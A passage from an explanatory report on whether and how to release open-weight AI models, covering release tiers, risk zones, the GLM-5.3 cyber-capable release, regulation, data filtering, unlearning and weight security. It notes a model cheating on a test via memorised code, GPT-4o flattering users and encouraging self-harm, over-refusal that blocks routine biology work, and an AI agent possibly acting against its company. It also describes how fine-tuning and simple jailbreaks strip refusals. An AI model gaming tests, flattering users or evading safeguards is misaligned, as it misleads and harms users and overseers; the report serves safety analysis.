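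|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Approved researchers or security teams, without the weights | Monitor use, change safeguards, end access |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Monitor use, change safeguards, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Controlled download | Approved users, who receive the weights | Hold users to a contract |
| Full release | Anyone | Publish updates and warnings |

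Structured access lets outside experts look for faults while the developer can still fix them. A controlled download is much closer to full release than it sounds, because a single approved user can make the weights public permanently by leaking them. A staged release does not have to end in publication. If early users find something alarming, the developer can stop, provided it has not already promised a release date it would be embarrassed to miss.

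### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues published a procedure for turning all this information into a decision. It has four dimensions.

The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including its rules and oversight. A developer that keeps its weights closed knows at least roughly what that setting is, but an open model can end up in a hospital, a bank or someone's unregulated private project.

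A threat source is anyone or anything that could set off the harm, including attackers, human error and flaws in the model. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to the developer's. An open release reaches all four groups at once. The groups can also help each other. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model, which an ordinary user can then download without special skill.

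Enabling capability is what the model can do for an attacker once the safeguards are gone. The most important capabilities are those without which a particular attack would fail. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because its computers are secure or because companies that make DNA to order check the sequences customers request.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable a few years later, if defences improve faster than attackers do.

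Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed model's safeguards reduce the risk of misuse, so it can be somewhat more capable before that risk becomes unacceptable. An open release removes those safeguards and lets more people misuse the model. They add that thresholds could rise over time if the community around open models becomes good at spotting threats. They don't quantify how much lower the thresholds should be.

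The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone fine-tunes the model maliciously, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends the release. A red line is an outcome that a companion framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI defines in advance as unacceptable.

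A closed model can stay in the yellow zone indefinitely while the company checks its users' identities and filters requests. These measures stop working when the weights are public. A model intended for open release can wait in the yellow zone while its developer tests it or gives defenders a head start, but full publication makes sense only if the developer believes that the risk has fallen to green. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't suspend access to it, and hosting sites, companies and governments have to deal with the consequences.

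### Taking a model through it

Suppose a company has trained a model, M, that is very good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Its specialists spend a month fine-tuning a copy to attack. The copy completes four out of ten simulated attacks on computer networks, while the best existing open model completes two and the best closed model seven. (All these figures are invented.)

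These scores measure enabling capability, but the company still has to interpret them. A team with more money might have got M to complete six attacks. The simulated networks may be easier to attack than real ones, which have staff watching them, or they may be harder. The companion framework specifies red lines for cyber offence. The company can check M against them, but it has to decide whether to test the version its specialists made or the better one that somebody might make next year.

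To assess the threat source, the company can calculate what it costs to run and fine-tune M. If M needs a large server, most ordinary users can't run it at home, but they could still rent access from someone who has removed the safeguards. Whether a professional team will offer this service depends on how much money it could make and how much it fears the police. The company can't determine either by testing M.

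The deployment environment is mostly unknown, because M has not been deployed yet. The company could look at how people used its previous model, but that model was also open, and nobody had to report what they did with it.

The company can partly measure resilience. It can find out how quickly large firms install security updates, and would probably also find that many hospitals take much longer. But M would itself change resilience, because defenders would use it to find and repair flaws. How much this helps depends on whether defenders get M before attackers do, and how many weeks earlier.

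The company now has a few numbers and several guesses, in different units. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all four dimensions together instead of testing each one separately. One reviewer might say that closed models are already better than M, that software companies need a few months to repair the worst flaws, and that M is therefore yellow now and green by the summer. Another might say that M completes twice as many attacks as anything criminals can currently run in private, that hospitals won't be ready by this summer or the next, and that M is red. They could agree on every measurement. The framework helps them see that they disagree about the baseline and the speed of repairs, but they can't use it to determine who is right.

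Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers of release, but they put the burden of proof more explicitly on the developer. They would open a model only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated, and they don't accept precedent, ideology or commercial pressure as reasons. By this standard, M would stay closed until the company had shown how hospitals would cope. If Krueger is right that tests can't show safety, the standard may be impossible for any very capable model to meet when read strictly. If it is read loosely, the two reviewers would have the same argument again, over what counts as credible evidence. To settle this, Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes and outside experts to assess models and define thresholds, so that the developer isn't the only judge of its own product.

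### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company presented the model as useful to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It claimed its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel. It also acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified and used the model once the weights were released.

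Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports the scores, most of which come from the company's own tests. GLM-5.3 succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in finding known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2 per cent, and the best closed models in the comparison scored slightly below GLM-5.3. The new model improved much more at exploiting flaws. It succeeded at 130 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2, 70 for the open model Kimi K3 and 293 for the best closed model.

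Z.ai writes on the card that these skills developed faster than it expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. Axios reports that the company had specifically let the model practise cyber tasks, so the skills were not entirely accidental. But their unexpectedly fast development suggests that a developer can't always choose its precautions before training, when it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do.

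Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. Organisations have to pass a security review only if their annual turnover is above $10 billion and they want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. A condition like this can make a cloud company more careful, but it is unlikely to apply to attackers, who can ignore the licence anyway.

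Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, cite this release as an example of structured access in practice. They don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in or how it did on the four dimensions, and the model card contains no results from the two weeks of safety tests. Outsiders know that Z.ai paused before the release, but they can't check whether any test result could have stopped it. Two weeks was also too short for CAISI to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2, and many organisations would not have installed a security update in that time, even if the partners had found a flaw on the first day.

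Other testers published their results after the release. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of Anthropic's attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, and that Anthropic could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards with relatively simple techniques. That finding suits Anthropic, but the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks it was asked to carry out. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models.

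In a separate exercise, Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original program can spot a change without identifying why it is dangerous, so high scores on such tests may overstate how well it finds flaws in code that wasn't in its training data. Closed models do this too, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than it affects the scores.

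Whether Z.ai was right to publish again depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 was nothing new compared with the best closed models, but most people could not use Mythos, and GLM-5.3 gave everyone something close to it in at least one test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, while Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. Temporary restrictions give defenders a head start but no lasting advantage. That could be enough if defenders use the two weeks to repair the most important flaws, and if the model does not later help attackers find many new ones.

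### Small risks and separate decisions

Even if every developer measures marginal risk correctly, the total risk can grow. Suppose each new open release raises the risk of a serious cyberattack by 2 per cent from its level just before that release. After ten releases, the risk is about 22 per cent higher than at the start (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), and after 35 it has roughly doubled. The tenth developer can still truthfully say that its model adds very little, because its baseline already includes the nine earlier releases.

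The calculation assumes that every release multiplies the risk again, which won't always be true. If a second model can do exactly what the first could, attackers gain nothing from it. Defences may also improve, and if they cut the risk by 2 per cent between releases, the total hardly changes. Still, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a substantial one, and Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold. A simple way to do this would be to compare each new model with the situation at a fixed date as well as with its latest competitor.

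Developers also decide separately, so the risk that at least one will release a model that ought to stay closed grows with their number, as in Bostrom's example of the engineered microorganism. Suppose 20 developers each have such a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the risk and publishing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If one of the 20 becomes perfectly careful, the chance falls only to 62 per cent. If all of them cut their error rate to 1 per cent, it falls to 18 per cent.

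Real mistakes are not independent. Developers who use the same flawed test may all be right or wrong together, which would make the chance of at least one wrongful release closer to 5 per cent than to 64. But developers also differ in how much they care about the risk, and the least cautious one may have an error rate far above 5 per cent. Özcan and colleagues write that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open.

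Wrongly withholding a harmless model does less damage than wrongly releasing a dangerous one. If 19 developers withhold a harmless model, the public can still use the one that the twentieth releases. When developers decide separately, the industry therefore moves towards openness whatever most of them think, and one company's good procedure makes little difference unless the others adopt it too.

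### Who can require a test or stop a release

The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including open models, to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training computation exceeds a set threshold. Providers must meet these duties, but following the Code of Practice that explains how to comply is voluntary. Someone who downloads such a model and changes it enough can become its provider under the Act and take on duties of their own.

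Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, impose fines and order a provider to restrict or recall a model, but developers don't need its approval to release one. A recall order can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so the Commission's strongest power is likely to come too late for open weights.

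China's Interim Measures of 2023 apply to both open and closed models. Regulators can require a security assessment before a company offers certain generative AI services to the Chinese public, but Özcan and colleagues point out that the rules mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on unexpected dangerous abilities. The rules are also better suited to services than to weights that anyone abroad can download. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on rules about prohibited uses and to tell users about the risks.

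The Chinese government has so far mostly encouraged open release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also says the government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, it would probably be the first government to stop frontier open releases on a large scale, and its reasons might have little to do with safety.

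In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for advanced AI developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Six months later, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks but does not prescribe how they must manage them. CAISI can download and test any open model, but developers do not need its assessment before release. The mandatory tests that Amodei has called for would need new legislation.

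On 1 September 2026, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls this a blatant double standard. The criticism has some force on safety, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an American open model too, and a warning based on a model's origin gives little information about what the model can do.

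The House committees worry about origin for a different reason, because they fear American companies will come to depend on models whose developers answer to Beijing. They also see danger in the models' capabilities, and say that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3. They recommend building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running, among other measures. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories a reason to supply that alternative. The laboratories want permission to cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law, and in return they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, provided the models first pass independent risk evaluations. This would make outside tests a condition of release, at least for the companies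 that accept the bargain, but it would also put the evaluators under pressure whenever a deadline approached.

The Trump administration has been considering a milder step, which is to require American companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service, to disclose this on their websites, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The newspaper adds that officials have stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies, although Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its other name, Zhipu. The list restricts what Americans may export to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models, and neither would a disclosure rule. The rule might persuade some businesses to switch to an American model, but anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 for an attack would have no reason to disclose it.

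## Do safeguards last once anyone can change the weights?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model's filters and account monitoring stay on the developer's servers. The developer can publish the filters too, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them. The only safeguards that remain are those trained into the weights, and someone who wants to remove them can work on it in private for as long as they like.

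How much protection this removes depends on how many refusals came from the provider's filters. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biology tasks for AI agents, distinguishes refusals by the model itself from blocks by the provider's safety filter. In most combinations of model and agent software, the filter caused most refusals. The model might have refused many of the same requests, but this can't be known when the filter acts first. Still, a model that often refuses requests when offered as a service may refuse far fewer when someone runs its weights at home.

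Companies that use open models can install their own filters, as Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend in joint guidance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. These filters protect a company and its customers but don't restrain an attacker.

### How refusals wear off

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, after it has learned most of what it knows. This safeguard is fragile because, according to a 2023 explanation quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that makes an ability seem to be gone, and a little more fine-tuning on a related task can bring it back.

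Further fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards even when it isn't malicious. Suppose a hospital trains an open model on its discharge letters. The training adjusts the weights to make the model better at writing letters but doesn't reward it for refusing dangerous requests, so it can weaken the refusals. Tse and colleagues report that harmless, commonly used datasets have had this effect. Merging a model with another or compressing it can also weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact, according to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance. If the hospital tested only the letters, it wouldn't notice the damage.

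Deliberately removing a model's refusals takes little effort. Casper and colleagues write that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo even the best safety training, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

### What GLM and Claude refused

The non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude in these fields, so a criminal would have found GLM-5.2 far more useful even though it was slightly weaker.

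CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, but they seem to have blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than those of American models did. GLM-5.2 may also have resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, better than other Chinese open models. But as CAISI notes, these tests involved only prompts, and someone who hosts the model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

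As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After Anthropic's researchers altered the weights to remove the refusals, it refused only 6 per cent of such requests, and its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, refused 14 per cent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's post on these tests, reports that simple techniques bypassed the released model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. None of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

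Removing a model's refusals gives the user access to abilities the model already had, so the added danger depends on what the refusals were blocking. For GLM-5.3 that is a lot, because it wrote working attacks almost as often as Anthropic's Mythos did. If a model has few dangerous abilities, removing its refusals adds little danger, however easy they are to remove. OpenAI relied on this when it published gpt-oss, after testing a copy that it had fine-tuned to be harmful.

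Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the attacks itself, so its perfect score for Claude is not strong evidence that closed safeguards hold. O'Brien and colleagues expect that filters on a closed model can make successful attacks much rarer but are unlikely to stop them all. Casper and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which researchers used developers' fine-tuning services to bring out harmful behaviour without having the weights. Closed safeguards also fail by blocking legitimate work. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the systems that refused more harmful tasks also refused more routine ones, so a provider that tightens its filters against terrorists will probably also block more biologists.

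The developer of a closed model can at least withdraw a version that fails. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for its open model gpt-oss-120b, because it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded, at a rate of more than three million a month.

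### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this for biology. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for words from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects relevant to biological weapons. More than 90 per cent of documents pass immediately. Any document with at least two of the words goes to a second, much smaller language model, which scores how likely it is to contain dangerous knowledge. The filter removes documents that score above a set threshold. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power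 needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes everything the word list flags, about 8 or 9 per cent of all documents, including many harmless ones.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing randomly among the four answers. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and created a harder version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

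They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text related to biological threats to test how long the filtering would remain effective. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two high-end chips. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not bring back any dangerous knowledge, so the hospital in the earlier example would not need to worry about this.

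Ten thousand steps is still not many, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred can almost certainly run thousands. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, say that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good text to train on may be harder. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help. If so, filtering would stop many individuals but not a state. Nobody has measured how much a truly dangerous dataset would cost or how well it would work.

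The researchers also tried to teach a model false information about biological threats by mixing rewritten scientific documents into the last phase of training. But the false documents often made the filtered models score higher on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to help them guess.

Later results are mostly encouraging. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. They suggest that a small model mainly learns general patterns of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one also learns specialised facts that it can't get from the documents left after filtering. But 5 billion weights is far below the size of a frontier model. Casper and colleagues say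 it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need much more thorough filtering, or whether they could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. They also report that filtering has failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers publish so little about what they filter that it is hard to tell why.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

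Filtering training data works best on precise facts that appear in only a few documents, as is often the case with knowledge about modifying viruses. A developer can remove specialised virology papers and keep most of the biology literature, and a model trained without those papers can't easily predict their experimental results.

Hacking depends more on a general skill. A model that can read a program, predict what it will do and notice a mistake can use that ability to fix the mistake or exploit it. A developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a capable hacker, because the developer would want to keep the ordinary code that taught the model to program. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely connected with useful ones.

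Developers also improve models' hacking skills after initial training. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks at that stage, and filtering the documents used in initial training could not have prevented what it learned from them. Z.ai could have left out the practice, but the model would then have been less useful to defenders.

Filtering is also poorly suited to controlling how a model behaves. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this happens because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can keep a model ignorant of a subject but can't determine how it behaves.

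### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts. Models trained on filtered data did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Many AI agents can search the web, so they may find such texts on their own.

The researchers doubt that giving a model a search tool helps attackers much, because anyone who can do so could also use the tool without the model. How much it helps depends on how much expertise it takes to search well. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at finding specialised answers online, and that a model without specialist knowledge may be at the same disadvantage as a person without it. As far as they know, nobody has tested this with large models on realistic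 tasks. If such models do search poorly, filtering gives more protection than the open-book questions suggest, since those questions came with the right passage.

For a closed model, this weakness of filtering can be an advantage. The developer could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let the model read it only in sessions with trusted scientists. This wouldn't work for a published model, because its users could connect it to any database they liked.

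### Training a finished model to forget

Unlearning means training a model so that it can no longer use dangerous knowledge it already has. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch on filtered data. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer shows the model harmful and harmless examples and looks at its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Training then changes the activations for harmful examples until their direction is unrelated to the original, while keeping those for harmless examples the same. The aim is to disrupt the model's processing of dangerous subjects only.

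Developers can also make a model more resistant to tampering by repeatedly simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model so that the attacks are less effective. In latent adversarial training, for instance, they disturb the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway.

These defences perform much better in their developers' tests than in independent ones. Developers often report that a model resisted fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. Developers usually train against a narrow range of attacks, and a model that resists those may fail against others. Some methods survive several rounds of fine-tuning, but the models tend to lose a lot of general knowledge and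 fluency.

In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking alone worked as well as filtering when the model was asked ordinary questions, and slightly better on the multiple-choice version. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text. This suggests that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the model and only made it hard to reach.

Circuit breaking can still be a useful addition to filtering. It prevented models from answering the open-book questions, which filtering alone couldn't do. Models with both defences also resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the relevant passage. This is the most realistic of the tests, since an attacker willing to fine-tune a model would presumably also be willing to give it a textbook.

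### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

In July 2026 Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to train a model so that its dangerous knowledge collects in parts the developer can remove. The method is meant to let a developer give virologists a model that knows virology and everyone else one that doesn't, without the expense of training two models.

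A language model consists of many layers, and most of the weights in a typical layer belong to a block called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is then

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. To remove the model's knowledge of virology, the developer sets the virology module's m to 0 in every layer, or deletes the module.

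For this to work, the knowledge has to be in the module. When the model trains on virology papers, only the core and the virology module are active. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). If the core learned from every virology paper, the model would be better at virology but would also remember more of it without the module. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work both with and without modules.

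Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They measured how well the model predicted unfamiliar text on each subject, and expressed this as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to predict the text as well as this one) ÷ (the ordinary model's full training)

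A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary one, and 0 means it has learned nothing useful about the subject. In a preliminary experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was switched on and 0.61 on one whose module was off. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65. The score of 0.61 is well above 0 because most of what helps a model predict one children's story also helps it predict another.

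With the realistic subjects, GRAM again came close to matching filtering, and it did almost as well as an ordinary model on general text. It needed no more training than one ordinary model, though the modules made the active part of the MLP blocks up to 10 per cent larger. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five versions would have taken five times as much training. The developer can also switch on any combination of the four modules, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

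GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers left half of the training data unlabelled. The models trained on filtered data learned a lot from the unlabelled dangerous documents and scored 0.85 on the forbidden subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM probably did better because once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Real training data contains many documents that a filter would miss, so this advantage could matter more in practice than the savings.

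Roland and colleagues' test of durability was much easier to pass than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues had used. This mostly reversed a form of unlearning that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the subject, but GRAM resisted the fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge.

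The GRAM paper suggests that a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing a model's weights. This would protect the public version only if the modules stayed secret. A developer that wants to publish only one harmless model could get a similar result by filtering the training data, at about the same cost and with less engineering. GRAM is more attractive to a company that also wants to sell a complete version to approved customers, or that doesn't trust its data labels.

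GRAM has the same difficulty with hacking as filtering does, because no method can cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap. The cybersecurity results don't show otherwise, since they measure how well a model predicts the text of research papers, not how well it breaks into computers. The researchers also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

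*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same principle to a model's behaviour. It tests larger models than GRAM does, with 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for ordinary fine-tuning. The method attaches the removable parts to a finished model whose own weights stay fixed, so those parts can hold only what the model learns from then on. This could help when a developer's monitoring misses some kinds of bad behaviour during training, but it wouldn't remove dangerous knowledge the model already had.

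### Open problems that affect release decisions

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems. Some concern what happens after a release, such as how to trace altered copies of a model. Others make it hard to predict what other people could do with the weights, and these matter more to a developer deciding whether to publish.

The most important of these is how to estimate the worst case. There is no standard set of attacks for testing a model, and the result can change with the attacker's data, settings and method. Trying every combination is impractical, and nobody knows which ones a tester can safely leave out. It isn't clear that tamper resistance can make misuse meaningfully harder if an attacker still needs only a few hours of computing to get past it.

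Two other problems limit which models filtering can make safe enough to publish. If nobody can separate harmful skills from useful ones, filtering might justify releasing a model that is good at chemistry or medicine but not one that is excellent at programming. And if a model can make full use of dangerous information it finds online, the developer can't rely on its ignorance alone as a safeguard and has to test it with a search tool.

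Few developers report working on any of this. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering. The others may have done more than they reported, but a company gains little commercially from a safeguard that its customers never notice and a determined attacker can eventually remove.

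## Can a developer keep its model from being stolen or copied?

Safeguards rarely last once anyone can change a model's weights, so a developer that fears misuse may keep the weights private. A thief who copies them can do whatever the user of an open model can, and the developer may not know that the copy exists. According to RAND, most intrusions by highly skilled groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

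Theft can also end a lead that the developer meant to use for safety work. If a rival stole the finished AI and switched it on immediately, even the developer with a year's lead in Bostrom's example would have to skip its six months of safety work or come second. Weight security protects the lead, but a company could still use the year to sell its product instead.

### RAND's five security levels

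For its 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security professionals and staff of AI companies. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skills and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. A company at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching class and all weaker ones.

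| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, insider checks, two independent layers of security |
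| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Strict limits on any connection to a completely isolated network |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL4 is meant to stop operations that the leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, so it may fail if a state makes one company's weights a top priority. A state that believed AGI was close would have good reason to do so.

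The experts largely agreed about what weak attackers can do, but much less about what states can do, because state operations rarely become public. RAND therefore thinks its estimates may be too low. It also assumes the thief is a foreign government acting in secret. Weights would be much harder to protect from a company's own government if that government were willing to use force against the company.

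The levels describe attackers as they were in 2024, and AI is making attackers more capable. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help adversaries with few resources. The research organisation Epoch AI reported one example in *Open-weight models* in October 2026. The AI model GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users to produce working exploits for the flaws being fixed. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If criminals can do this routinely, a company at SL3 will need stronger defences to keep stopping the same people.

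### How the defences work

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies, because a thief needs to steal only the least protected one. At SL2, the company stores the weights only on servers and keeps track of every copy. At SL3, it moves the weights to a few dedicated machines.

The company also limits who and what can read the weights. RAND recommends copy-resistant interfaces for staff. The code behind them should be short and do only a few simple things, since each extra function could contain a flaw that an attacker could use. Several people must approve the most sensitive actions, so a thief would need accomplices.

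These limits also help against outsiders, since a hacker with an employee's password can do whatever the employee can. A company at SL3 also monitors how its staff use the weights and hires outside experts to play a dishonest employee. It can plant decoys that look valuable but nobody has an honest reason to open. An AI agent with access to the company's systems needs similar limits, because it may act against the company on its own.

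Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or while they travel across a network, but a processor has to decrypt them before using them. An attacker who controls the machine may be able to read them then. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this with special hardware that decrypts data only inside a protected area, which the rest of the machine can't read. RAND includes it at SL4 where suitable hardware is available.

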